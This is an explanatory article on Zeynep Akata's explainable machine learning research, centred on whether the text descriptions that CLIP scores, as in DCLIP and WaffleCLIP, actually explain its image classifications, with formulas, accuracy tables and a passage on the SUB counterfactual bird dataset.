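# Zeynep Akata's research on what CLIP and similar vision-language models rely on

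## CLIP, text descriptions and Zeynep Akata's research aim

Zeynep Akata is a computer scientist who works on explainable machine learning, which tries to give people usable reasons for what a trained model does. She is a professor at the Technical University of Munich and directs the Institute for Explainable Machine Learning at Helmholtz Munich, a research centre. Much of her work combines images with language. She and her co-authors have also tested the assumption that when an image classifier scores phrases against a picture, the phrases with high scores explain its decision. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), including Akata, found that random words raised the accuracy of the classifier CLIP about as much as real descriptions did. The descriptions came from a method that its inventors had presented as explainable.

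### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a direction in a space the two networks share. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

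CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. It computes the cosine similarity of every image in the batch with every text, more than a billion combinations in all. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Training adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lower that of all the other combinations. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the words of each caption. A model that predicted them in order learned ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, three times more slowly than one that ignored word order. Matching whole texts to images was four times more efficient than predicting words without regard to order.

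CLIP is trained to pick out the right caption from a batch. It can use any cue that separates that caption from the others, so training doesn't require it to take each word into account.

Classification reuses the same matching. For an image $x$ and a list of classes, one writes a prompt $f(c)$ for each class $c$, usually "A photo of a {class}.", and embeds it with the text network $\phi_L$. One embeds the image with the image network $\phi_I$ and picks the class whose prompt is most similar:

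$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\ \phi_L(f(c))\big)$$

This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on labelled images of those classes. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

The wording of the prompt matters. A bare class name can be ambiguous: ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets is a dog. Captions on the internet are also rarely single words. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a" before the name, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 different prompts per class, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small ...". Both of these go into the average for every class, so the gain can hardly depend on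 the size of the object in the picture, and averaging helps even if the added words carry no information about the class.

### Descriptions from a language model

A class name doesn't show what in the image led CLIP to choose it. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, proposed comparing the image with descriptions of each class instead. Later papers, including the one by Roth and colleagues, call this method DCLIP.

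It starts with a question to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time: what are useful features for distinguishing a given category in a photo? GPT-3 answers with a list. For a lemur it included a long tail, large eyes and clawed hands and feet. Each item on the list is a descriptor. DCLIP joins every descriptor to the class name in the pattern "{class} which (is/has/etc) {descriptor}", because many descriptors only make sense relative to a class: a long tail on a mouse is shorter than a short tail on an elephant. CLIP then scores the image against each of these prompts, and the class score is the mean,

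$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\ \phi_L(p_i)\big)$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the prompts for class $c$, one for each of its $n$ descriptors. If three prompts for "hen" scored 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27, the class would score 0.29. The class with the highest mean wins. Dividing by the number of descriptors keeps classes with long lists from having an advantage, and a hen whose feet are out of the frame loses only a little.

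Menon and Vondrick called the model "explainable by construction" because its class score is a sum of descriptor scores. They argued that checking which descriptors scored high shows why the model chose one class and rejected another. In their example, an image gets the label "tiger" because "the model saw its stripes rather than its tail". They contrasted this with heatmaps and other explanations that researchers compute after the model has made a decision, which may not reflect how it made that decision.

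The arithmetic supports part of this. Each descriptor score does enter the decision, which is more than one can say of a caption written afterwards. But CLIP scales all its embeddings to length one, so a cosine is a plain product of two vectors, and the mean of several products with the same image equals one product with the mean of the text vectors:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v \cdot t_i \;=\; v \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i\Big)$$

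Here $v$ is the image embedding and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the embeddings of the prompts. In effect, DCLIP compares the image with one averaged text vector per class. Radford and colleagues did nearly the same with their 80 prompts, except that they also rescaled the average. The descriptor scores correctly break down that comparison, but they do not show why any single prompt scored high. Every prompt contains the class name, which could account for a high score.

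DCLIP raised ImageNet accuracy from 58.46% to 62.97% with one CLIP model and from 72.97% to 76.16% with the largest that Menon and Vondrick tried. The gain was up to about 7 points on satellite images, but only 0.4 to 1.8 points on a benchmark of 200 bird species, where descriptions of beaks and wings should help most. The baseline in all these comparisons was CLIP with the category name, and Radford and colleagues had already gained almost 5 points on ImageNet by using prompts that describe no class in particular. The accuracy figures alone are therefore weak evidence that the content of the descriptors caused the improvement.

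Two other experiments in the paper are better evidence for it. Menon and Vondrick added photographs of two things that became famous only after CLIP was trained: the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and the word game Wordle. With descriptors from GPT-3, the system retrieved all of them, while CLIP with the name alone retrieved 10% and 0%. They also found that the descriptors for "wedding" favoured Western ceremonies, with a groom in a tuxedo. When they added other clothing to the descriptors, such as a dashiki or a kimono, accuracy on weddings from other cultures rose significantly. The words clearly changed what the classifier could do in these cases, but the tests were small. They covered two new categories with a handful of images each, and one set of wedding pictures that Menon and Vondrick had collected themselves.

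They also reported failures. GPT-3 sometimes described a jackfruit's taste and smell, which no photograph shows, and it described the Vespa scooter as a wasp. CLIP matched the prompt "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" especially well to stock photos of jaguars, most of all those with the word "stock" printed on them. Someone who saw only the descriptor scores for such a picture would conclude that CLIP had recognised a stocky build.

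DCLIP is loosely related to an older design, the concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses the name for a classifier that first predicts a set of human-chosen concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. One of the paper's models grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can correct that value and see the grade change. These corrections are meaningful only if the model's "bone spur" value tracks bone spurs, which Koh and colleagues checked by measuring how accurately the model predicted each concept.

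Their models needed images that people had annotated with concepts. CLIP removed that requirement because it can score any phrase against any image, and according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026) it has become the predominant base for concept bottleneck models. *Rounded or Streamlined* (2026) still gives the language model almost the same question that Menon and Vondrick wrote for GPT-3, now about parts of objects. But the check against annotations has been lost. DCLIP has no labels for whether a given hen shows its beak, and because every prompt includes the class name, the prompt can convey information about the class even if the descriptor contributes nothing.

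### Akata's aim: decisions that come with reasons

Akata also came to explanation through attributes. She studied in Edirne and Aachen, took her doctorate in Grenoble, and worked in Saarbrücken, Berkeley and Amsterdam before becoming a professor in Tübingen in 2019. She moved to her Munich posts in 2024. In 2013 she developed attribute label embedding, a method that lets a classifier recognise a class from a description alone. Leopoldina's *Explaining AI decisions using a combination of images and language* (2025), the announcement of a prize for her work, gives the example of a system trained only on cats and dogs that can identify a zebra when given a list of a zebra's characteristics.

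Akata told Authaler (2021) that such features "can be used as a means for explanation, too", in *Towards AI systems that can explain decisions*, a portrait of her Tübingen group. She wanted to generate explanations in natural language, and she approached Trevor Darrell of Berkeley during a conference break to say that she had a dataset and an idea and needed help.

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) came out of that collaboration and distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An introspection explanation describes how the model reached its output, for example that a bird is a western grebe because filter 2 has a high activation. A justification explanation describes how the visible evidence fits the output, for example that the bird is a western grebe because it has red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues chose justification because it may be more useful to people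 who know little about computer vision. Their system writes a sentence based on an image and the class that a classifier has predicted for it. Training rewards the sentence for resembling people's descriptions of the bird and for containing enough detail to identify the species, but does not reward it for naming the features that the classifier used.

Menon and Vondrick later made the same objection to a related system, which Akata, Dong Huk Park and others had described in a 2018 paper on multimodal explanations. They argued that the system's sentences need not be what the classifier bases its decision on. DCLIP was supposed to solve this problem.

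Akata has continued to present justification in language as the goal. In her Alfried Krupp Award lecture of October 2023, *Explainability in Deep Learning Through Communication* (Akata, 2023), she used a dialogue about a photograph of a bird. When asked what the bird is, the system answers that it is a cardinal because it is red, with a red beak and a black face. When asked why it is not a vermilion flycatcher, another red bird, the system answers that it does not have black wings. The second answer is contrastive, meaning that it separates two alternatives. Akata's slides, drawing on the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, describe good explanations as contrastive, simple and broad.

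When she explains publicly why this matters, she focuses on the user. "Thinking about explainability from the user's perspective is really necessary", she told Authaler. She said a system that people can question must make coherent statements and point to the right attributes in the picture, comparing this to "questioning a witness in court" to find out whether the witness is consistent. The link to trust appears mostly in texts about her work. CORDIS's *Making robots explain their actions*, the European Union's description of her research project DEXIM, says that people can justify decisions in words and point to the evidence, whereas opaque systems fail to build trust with their users.

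The courtroom comparison is good partly because it also shows where the approach can fail. A witness can be consistent and right about every visible fact but still be wrong about why they acted as they did. Similarly, the sentence about the cardinal could be true of the bird even if the classifier had relied on something else, such as the kind of branch the bird was sitting on.

Akata raised this worry herself in October 2025, when she asked on Bluesky what would follow if a concept bottleneck model "actually doesn't look at attributes when it explains the classification decision" (Akata, 2025). The post introduced a set of synthetic bird images with unusual attributes, which her group had built to stress-test such explanations.

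Akata's most recent statement for a general audience is "To Trust AI, We Need to Understand What Goes on Behind the Scenes", a May 2026 research film from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), where she is a principal investigator. In it she says, "You can think of a foundation model like a mirror to society", and adds that a distorted mirror gives a distorted image. (A foundation model is a large model, such as CLIP, that others adapt to many tasks.) According to the summary in MCML's *Zeynep Akata* (2026), she argues that researchers should use explainability to guide the development of models rather than just to audit them, by finding the components responsible for flawed decisions and adjusting them.

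Explanations must meet a higher standard for this purpose than in the bird dialogue. A true sentence about the bird helps a user learn to tell cardinals from flycatchers, even if it doesn't describe how the classifier reached its decision. But an engineer who wants to repair the classifier needs to know what actually caused the decision, since a plausible but mistaken reason would lead to a change in the wrong place.

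A phrase that scores highly in DCLIP may fit the image without showing what the model relied on. Given a photograph of a cardinal, DCLIP might return a high score for "cardinal, which has a black face". The phrase fits the bird, and its score is part of the sum that decided the class. But the score could be high because of the black face or because the prompt contains the word "cardinal", and the score alone doesn't show which.

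## WaffleCLIP: replacing descriptions with random words

In 2023, Roth and colleagues tested whether the content of a descriptor matters by replacing it with something without content and checking whether accuracy fell. They used the CLIP models of 2021 and descriptors from GPT-3. They had noticed that many of the descriptors were odd. GPT-3 described a single class as both "steamed" and "fried", and it gave Peking duck, a category of food, "webbed feet". For a dataset of aircraft, it gave the Airbus A300 "two lens ports" and "a mode dial", which are parts of a camera, and described the Tornado fighter as a funnel-shaped cloud. With these descriptors, DCLIP still scored 26.94% on the aircraft dataset, compared with 24.99% for CLIP with the plain prompt.

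### The method

WaffleCLIP, named after waffling around the class name, keeps DCLIP's scoring and changes only the descriptors:

1. Compute the average number of words in the dataset's class names and the average number of characters per word.
2. Generate 15 random word sequences and 15 random character strings of about that size, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m".
3. Add each of the 30 to every class name, in the pattern "A photo of a {class}, which (is/has/etc) {random sequence}."
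4. Average the similarities over the 30 prompts, as DCLIP does.

All classes share the same 30 sequences, and the method needs no language model. Roth and colleagues ran it with seven random seeds and reported the average.

Roth and colleagues also made the comparison with CLIP fairer by putting "A photo of a" in front of the class name in both methods. CLIP then scored 62.01% on ImageNet and DCLIP scored 63.12%. Even without random words, this change reduced Menon and Vondrick's gain from 4.5 points to 1.1.

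### Why averaging can help without meaning

DCLIP's averaging amounts to comparing the image with one mean text vector per class. This can correct a mistake, as in a toy example with two dimensions and two prompts per class. The image embedding is (0.6, 0.8), and the correct class is A.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: text embedding | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) |
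| Class A: similarity to the image | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Class B: text embedding | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Class B: similarity to the image | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Prompt 2 alone gives class B, which is wrong. Averaging the scores across prompts gives class A, the correct class, by 0.88 to 0.80. Taking the dot product of the image vector with each class's mean text vector gives the same two scores.

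The mean vectors here have a length of 0.89 rather than 1. In general, the more the embeddings of a class's prompts differ, the shorter its mean vector and the lower its score. Some methods remove this effect by rescaling the mean to length 1, as Radford and colleagues did. Roth's code for WaffleCLIP (2023) averages the similarities by default and offers the rescaled mean as an option. Averaging the embeddings of several prompts is still common. For example, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) builds its class vectors for "man" and "woman" this way.

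A little more algebra shows what shared random words can do. Write the embedding of class $c$ with descriptor $i$ as

$$t_{c,i} = a_c + b_i + e_{c,i}$$

Here $a_c$ is what the class name contributes whatever the descriptor, $b_i$ is what the descriptor contributes whatever the class, and $e_{c,i}$ is the remainder, which depends on the particular combination. Averaged over the descriptors, the score for an image $v$ is

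$$\text{score}(c) = v\cdot a_c + v\cdot \bar{b} + v\cdot \bar{e}_c$$

If every class has the same descriptors, $v\cdot\bar{b}$ is the same for every class and can't change which one scores highest. The remainders differ between classes, but if they point in unrelated directions, their average shrinks as the number of descriptors grows, leaving mainly the contribution of the class name. The plain prompt "A photo of a {class}." also has a remainder, but with only one prompt it isn't averaged out. Whether averaging raises accuracy depends on whether the remainders are mostly noise, which has to be tested by experiment.

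### Results and controls

The main experiment used eight datasets: ImageNet, ImageNetV2 (a second test set for ImageNet), the 200 bird species, the satellite images of EuroSAT, and collections of places, food, pets and textures. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent for three CLIP models with different image networks. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, ViT-L/14 is a larger one, and ResNet-50 is an older design.

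| Descriptors | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 57.34 | 67.34 | 52.51 |
| GPT-3's, for the right class (DCLIP) | 58.56 | 69.14 | 54.77 |
| Random words and characters (WaffleCLIP) | 58.57 | 68.95 | 54.20 |
| One random set of GPT-3's, shared by all classes | 58.16 | 68.80 | 54.71 |
| A different random set of GPT-3's for each class | 56.82 | 67.57 | 53.32 |
| The same, with five times as many | 58.02 | 68.93 | 54.90 |
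| GPT-3's, with the words scrambled | 57.55 | 67.91 | 54.31 |
| GPT-3's, with lists swapped between classes | 55.03 | 65.69 | 51.72 |

With ViT-B/32, random words matched GPT-3's descriptors almost exactly. This near tie is partly luck, since WaffleCLIP's average with that model has an uncertainty of 0.41 points. With the other two models, random words did slightly worse than the descriptors, achieving about 90% and 75% of DCLIP's gain over CLIP. They did clearly worse on some datasets. On textures, where the classes have names like "marbled" and "scaly", DCLIP was ahead with all three models, by 2.7 points with the largest model.

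The two methods could be equally accurate for different reasons. GPT-3's descriptors could add a point of accuracy through their meaning, while random words add the same amount through averaging. The other rows of the table help distinguish these two effects.

For the shared set, Roth and colleagues pooled all of GPT-3's descriptors for a dataset, randomly drew as many as a class has on average, and gave that same set to every class. The content of these descriptors can't favour the right class, because every class has the same ones. Accuracy still averaged 58.16% over the eight datasets, 0.4 points below DCLIP. The gap comes entirely from EuroSAT, where results varied by several points between random draws. On the other seven datasets, the shared set averaged 60.79% and DCLIP 60.74%.

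Giving each class its own random set instead lowered accuracy to 56.82%, below plain CLIP. The descriptors came from the same pool in the same numbers, so the loss must come from no longer sharing them between classes. This fits the algebra, because $\bar{b}$ now varies between classes and no longer cancels. With five times as many descriptors per class, the averages move closer together again, and accuracy recovered to 58.02%.

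Accuracy fell the most, to 55.03%, when each class received the complete list of descriptors that GPT-3 had written for some other class. This was 2.3 points below CLIP without any descriptors. The descriptors in such a list share a theme and often contain keywords for their original class, so averaging doesn't remove their influence. The meaning of descriptors therefore does affect CLIP's predictions, at least when the descriptors are wrong.

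Swapping the lists hurt accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. Accuracy on places fell from 40.47% to 35.52%, and on EuroSAT from 43.29% to 33.63%. On the 200 birds it was 52.52% with swapped lists and 52.47% with the right ones, and the other two CLIP models showed no real loss on birds either. This is probably because every bird's list describes bills, wings and plumage, so a swapped list gets the details wrong but still describes a bird. If so, CLIP's accuracy falls when a description belongs to a different kind of thing, but doesn't improve with the details that distinguish one species from another, which are the whole explanation in a dialogue like Akata's about the cardinal and the flycatcher.

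Scrambling kept each class's words but broke up the phrases. Accuracy was 57.55%, which Roth and colleagues interpreted as close to DCLIP's and as further support for averaging. But that is only 0.2 points above CLIP, so scrambling removed most of DCLIP's gain. Some of that loss may be unrelated to meaning, because each class again had its own jumble of words, so their effects couldn't cancel out.

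Another control keeps the descriptors but scores each class by its best-matching descriptor instead of the mean over all of them. Roth and colleagues argued that if the descriptors' content helped, picking the most suitable one should help too. Over eleven datasets (the eight plus flowers, aircraft and cars), accuracy was 54.74% with the maximum, 56.05% with the mean and 55.01% with plain CLIP. Oxford Pets was an exception, rising from 86.54% to 88.03%.

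This control is weaker than the shared set. Taking the maximum removes the benefit of averaging and favors any class with one unusually high-scoring prompt, so a drop would be expected even if CLIP represented the meaning of every descriptor moderately well. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024), a reply to the WaffleCLIP paper, instead uses the maximum to compare sets of descriptors without the benefit of averaging.

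Roth and colleagues also tested whether any kind of noise would work. They kept the prompt unchanged and drew 30 random vectors around each class's text embedding $\phi_c$, with density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,\phi_c\cdot z)$ for a vector $z$ of length one. A large $\kappa$ keeps the vectors close to $\phi_c$, and accuracy was then the same as CLIP's. Accuracy dropped as $\kappa$ fell, sharply from about 10,000 down, and no setting gave a notable gain. That makes sense, because noise spread evenly around a vector averages back to the same vector, including any error from the plain prompt. Random words pass through the text network together with the class name, so each gives a different error and the average can be better than any one prompt.

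Hand-written prompts are the more practical comparison. Thirty templates from Radford and colleagues' list of 80, such as "A {class} in a video game.", averaged 55.58% over the eleven datasets, compared with 56.05% for DCLIP and 56.31% for WaffleCLIP. DCLIP gains 1.04 points over CLIP, and the templates, which describe no class in particular, achieve about half that gain.

Using several random descriptions matters more than whether they consist of words or characters, though that choice also has some effect. One random word sequence and one character string were enough to beat CLIP, and between 4 and 15 such pairs gave results comparable to DCLIP's. Character strings alone were about as good as the mixture with ViT-B/32 but scored 0.9 points lower with ViT-L/14. Words alone worked best with ResNet-50, reaching 55.24%, which is above DCLIP's result.

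Real descriptions can even lower accuracy. On a dataset of car models, DCLIP scored 57.08%, below CLIP's 58.54%, while WaffleCLIP scored 58.91%. Roth and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 described several BMW models in similar terms, which moved their embeddings too close together. WaffleCLIP also outperformed both CLIP and DCLIP on three harder variants of ImageNet, made up of sketches, artistic renditions and photographs that tend to fool classifiers. DCLIP scored below CLIP on two of them.

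These results weaken the case for reading descriptor scores as reasons for a classification. WaffleCLIP sums descriptor scores into a class score just as DCLIP does, so a correct breakdown of that score could list "cardinal, which is foot loud" with its own score, even though the random words don't describe a cardinal.

### What GPT-3's descriptors still add

Methods with similar accuracy can make different predictions. Roth and colleagues counted how many images changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, when they moved from CLIP to each method. DCLIP changed significantly more predictions than WaffleCLIP, including on datasets where WaffleCLIP was more accurate. So GPT-3's descriptors do influence individual predictions, but many of the changes cancel out in the overall accuracy. This matters for explanation, which is always about an individual prediction. However, the counts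 don't show that the named attributes caused the changes, since a stray keyword could also change a prediction.

Roth and colleagues also combined random words with GPT-3's descriptors and concluded that the two complement each other, citing a rise from 58.57% to 60.21% with ViT-B/32. However, the second figure also reflects the addition of the broad concepts described below. The paper reports 59.47% for random words with concepts, so GPT-3's descriptors account for about 0.7 points of the rise. The eight results behind the 59.47% actually average 59.68%, which lowers the descriptors' contribution to about 0.5 points, mostly from EuroSAT.

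The result files that Roth published with the code contain the missing comparison without concepts. In them, mixing GPT-3's descriptors with random words raises the ViT-B/32 average from 58.57% to 58.93%. For ViT-L/14, Roth and colleagues report a rise from 68.95% to 69.53%. The code keeps the total number of descriptors constant, so these gains don't come from having more prompts. The gains are small, and on flowers, aircraft and cars the average fell slightly, from 51.78% to 51.67%, when GPT-3's descriptors were added to random words and concepts.

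### Broad concepts

Roth and colleagues proposed asking GPT-3 what the classes in a dataset have in common, in five words or less, rather than what distinguishes each class. They add the answer, which they call a high-level concept, to every prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle." The concept can clarify what an ambiguous name like "boxer" refers to, but it doesn't favour one class by describing it, because all classes get the same concept.

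GPT-3 generated the concepts "bird", "land use", "place", "food" and "breed" for five of the eight datasets. For ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and textures, its outputs were too general, such as "object" or "adjective", so Roth and colleagues left the prompt unchanged. With one prompt per class, adding the concepts raised CLIP's average accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96%, which is above DCLIP. More than half of that rise comes from EuroSAT, where accuracy went from 40.78% to 48.86%. Without EuroSAT, DCLIP has the higher average, at 60.74% compared with 60.40%.

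EuroSAT looks like a good case for the idea, because class names such as "Industrial" and "Residential" don't indicate that the picture shows land from above. To check that the concept's meaning was responsible, Roth and colleagues tried every concept on every dataset. The table shows ViT-B/32 accuracy, with plain CLIP in the first column.

| Dataset | No concept | "bird" | "land use" | "place" | "food" | "breed" |
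|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.28 | 52.23 | 52.62 | 51.47 | 52.47 | 51.50 |
| EuroSAT | 40.78 | 41.89 | 48.86 | 40.61 | 47.81 | 44.19 |
| Places | 39.12 | 37.65 | 38.71 | 39.31 | 38.12 | 37.28 |
| Food | 82.59 | 79.86 | 81.98 | 83.35 | 84.66 | 79.41 |
| Pets | 85.06 | 83.65 | 82.42 | 79.91 | 83.54 | 86.73 |

Calling satellite images "food" raised accuracy by 7 points, almost as much as the 8 points from "land use". "Place" describes the images much better than "food" but didn't raise accuracy at all. The choice of word therefore matters on EuroSAT, but its effect doesn't follow from the word's meaning. EuroSAT also had the largest gain from adding a concept, so that gain is poor evidence that CLIP used the concept as intended. On birds, "land use" and "food" both gave higher accuracy than "bird". Roth and colleagues acknowledged these odd results and left them for future research.

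Food and pets support the idea much better. "Food" is clearly the best word for food, and "breed" is the only one of the five words that improves on using no concept for pets, where a wrong word lowers accuracy by 1.4 to 5.2 points. These datasets also contain ambiguous names, like "boxer" and "sphynx". The right word is also best for places, but it improves on using no concept by only 0.2 points. A broad category can thus help CLIP interpret a name, but it gives no reason for choosing one class over another, so it can't replace the explanation that DCLIP was meant to provide.

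### Random words as a check on later methods

Roth and colleagues recommended WaffleCLIP as a sanity check for any method that adds text from a language model, and researchers still compare against it. *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026) includes it among its baselines for classification without training examples. *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (2024) took a narrower lesson from it, which was to control for the number of descriptors. The paper's method asks a language model how a class differs from similar classes, and this produces more descriptors than DCLIP has. When the paper limits both methods to five descriptors per class, the comparative ones still do better on average. This comparison controls for the amount of averaging, but it doesn't test whether CLIP picks up the differences that the descriptors mention. That would require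 swapping or scrambling the descriptors.

Accuracy may be the wrong measure for that question if the class name stays in the prompt. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the class names and represented each image as a list of its similarities to the pooled descriptors of all classes. They compared each image's nearest neighbours in this representation with its nearest neighbours according to DINOv2, a model trained on images without text. Greater overlap between the two sets means that the descriptors preserve more visual structure.

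On two bird datasets and a general one, random descriptors had much lower overlap than GPT-3's, even though their classification accuracy was comparable. GPT-3's phrases therefore carry information about the pictures that CLIP can use without the class name, which the accuracy figures don't show. But the measure pools hundreds of phrases, and overlap could still be high if "a black face" scored high on birds that tend to have black faces, whether or not the face is visible in the photograph.

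## Whether CLIP recognises the attributes that a description names

WaffleCLIP's results leave open whether CLIP can recognise the attributes that a description names. It might be able to recognise a black face in a photograph, but the class name in every prompt might make this ability redundant. To test this, researchers have removed the class name from the descriptions, or changed an attribute in the picture and checked whether the model's answer changed.

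### Descriptions without the class name

Pingchuan Ma and colleagues at LMU Munich removed the class name in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, their reply to the WaffleCLIP paper. In their setup, each class has one prompt with its name and several descriptions without it. For apple pie these could be "An image of apple pie.", "crispy brown crust" and "graham cracker crust". Up to a constant factor, the score for an image $v$ is

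$$\text{score}(c) = w\,\cos(v, t_c) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(v, d_{c,i})$$

where $t_c$ is the embedding of the prompt with the name, $d_{c,1},\dots,d_{c,m}$ are the embeddings of the descriptions, and $w$ sets how much the name counts. The name occurs only once, so the descriptions can't help by supplying variations of it to average over.

Ma and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the descriptions:

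1. CLIP ranks the classes using their names alone, and the top three become the shortlist for the image.
2. Labelled training images show how similar each description in a large pool is, on average, to the images of each class.
3. Each class on the shortlist gets the five descriptions that best separate it from the other two.
4. The class on the shortlist with the highest score wins.

The table shows accuracy in per cent with $w = 0$, so the name no longer counts towards the score. The descriptions came from the language model Llama 3.

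| Who assigns descriptions to classes | ImageNet | Birds | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.08 | 0.43 | 2.45 | 1.01 |
| The language model | 11.65 | 3.47 | 17.77 | 3.19 |
| Ma and colleagues' selection | 50.10 | 41.53 | 43.09 | 51.52 |

CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet with the language model's own descriptions was more than a hundred times that of random assignment, so CLIP does get some information from them. It gets very little from descriptions of birds and flowers.

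The 50.10% depends on both class names and labelled images, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. CLIP's first guess from the name alone is right for 61.87% of ImageNet images, so the shortlist of three contains the right class at least that often. Picking from the shortlist at random would therefore be right for between 21% and 33% of images. The 0.08% for random assignment is about the rate for guessing among all 1,000 classes, which is too low a baseline for a method that chooses among three. The selected descriptions beat a random pick from the shortlist but are less accurate than CLIP's first guess.

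The labelled images matter because the selection accepts any text that scores higher for one class than for its rivals, even if the text is false. Ma and colleagues used up to 732 images per class on ImageNet and 29 on birds. Some of their example descriptions are plainly wrong. A ballroom got "skaters wearing figure skates", and the Bengal, a breed of cat, got "wrinkled face" and "bushy eyebrows and beard".

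They also apply the same selection to a random pool. They don't say what it contains, but their discussion of noise is about random strings like WaffleCLIP's. The results in the next table use the class name again, each with the best value of $w$. A very large $w$ gives plain CLIP, so even useless descriptions should do about as well as the first row.

| Descriptions | ImageNet | Birds | EuroSAT | Places | Textures | Flowers |
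|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 61.87 | 51.69 | 40.92 | 39.01 | 43.09 | 62.81 |
| DCLIP's, assigned at random | 61.88 | 52.00 | 41.46 | 38.98 | 43.24 | 62.81 |
| DCLIP's, for the right class | 61.99 | 51.79 | 43.31 | 39.91 | 43.09 | 62.97 |
| Selected from a random pool | 62.18 | 52.31 | 40.82 | 40.44 | 44.73 | 66.12 |
| Selected from DCLIP's pool | 62.57 | 53.80 | 49.89 | 42.64 | 47.23 | 66.37 |

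DCLIP's descriptions hardly help when they can't repeat the class name. On birds and textures, assigning descriptions to classes at random did slightly better than using the language model's assignments. Scoring the random assignments on the shortlist alone changed these results by at most 0.06 points. On ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, the results from random assignments and from the language model's assignments differed by at most 0.35 points on any dataset.

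On flowers, selection gained 3.3 points with the random pool and 3.6 with real descriptions, so nearly all of the gain must come from the labelled images. On birds, places and textures, real descriptions gained about 2.5 to 3.5 times as much as the random pool, so their content did contribute. The difference is largest on EuroSAT, at 9 points, but on that dataset the word "food" also helped CLIP almost as much as "land use".

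In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on ImageNet without class names or a shortlist. With GPT-3's descriptors, a ResNet-50 version of CLIP scored 59.47% when each prompt included the class name and 15.50% when it didn't. Using labelled images to choose the five best descriptors per class from the same pool raised the latter score to 19.40%. That is still far below Ma and colleagues' 50.10%, probably mainly because there was no shortlist, although the CLIP models and descriptor pools also differ.

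Accuracy rose to 45.53% when Gare and colleagues used a larger pool from attribute datasets, with no limit on the number of attributes per class. But a classifier that combines many scores can do well even if the texts are meaningless. In a separate experiment, a linear classifier trained on images' similarities to 1,024 texts reached 71.05% with real attributes and 65.37% with random strings. Gare and colleagues consider their results consistent with the WaffleCLIP finding, and recommend that anyone who presents descriptors as an explanation also report accuracy without class names. Their figures come from a single CLIP model from 2021, so newer models may or may not use descriptions better.

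Another of their experiments suggests that CLIP is sensitive to attributes. They collected pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, and CLIP's accuracy fell from 81.02% on the ordinary test set to 51.25% on these pictures. It tended to mistake a yellow aubergine for a lemon, for example. Some of the pictures were drawings or artificially coloured, which may explain part of the drop. But CLIP clearly responded to the colour, which led it to misidentify objects.

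### Familiar birds with one attribute replaced

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025), with Akata as senior author, tests for the opposite error, in which a model misidentifies an object's attributes because the object is familiar. The dataset builds on CUB, a benchmark of 200 bird species, and contains 38,400 generated images of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown or a cardinal with a needle-shaped bill. A model that relies on what blue jays usually look like will report that the jay's crown is blue instead of yellow.

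Such images are hard to make because image generators have the same habit. When Bader and colleagues asked the generator FLUX for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it drew an ordinary blue jay. FLUX starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt. Their solution, Tied Diffusion Guidance, generates two images at once from the same starting noise, one of the blue jay with a yellow crown and one of just "a bird" with a yellow crown, which FLUX finds easy. At each step FLUX predicts the noise to remove from each image. For each element $i$ of the two predictions $\epsilon^{(1)}$ and $\epsilon^{(2)}$, the method replaces the first with

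$$\mu_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\epsilon^{(1)}_i + \epsilon^{(2)}_i\big) & \text{if the two are among the most similar} \\ \epsilon^{(1)}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and treats the second in the same way. At first this averages every element, so the images develop together and the blue jay acquires the crown. The share of averaged elements then falls to zero, which lets the blue jay's own features return. The second image is only a guide, and Bader and colleagues discard it. For patterns and bill shapes the guide is a particular species, such as a brown thrasher for a spotted breast.

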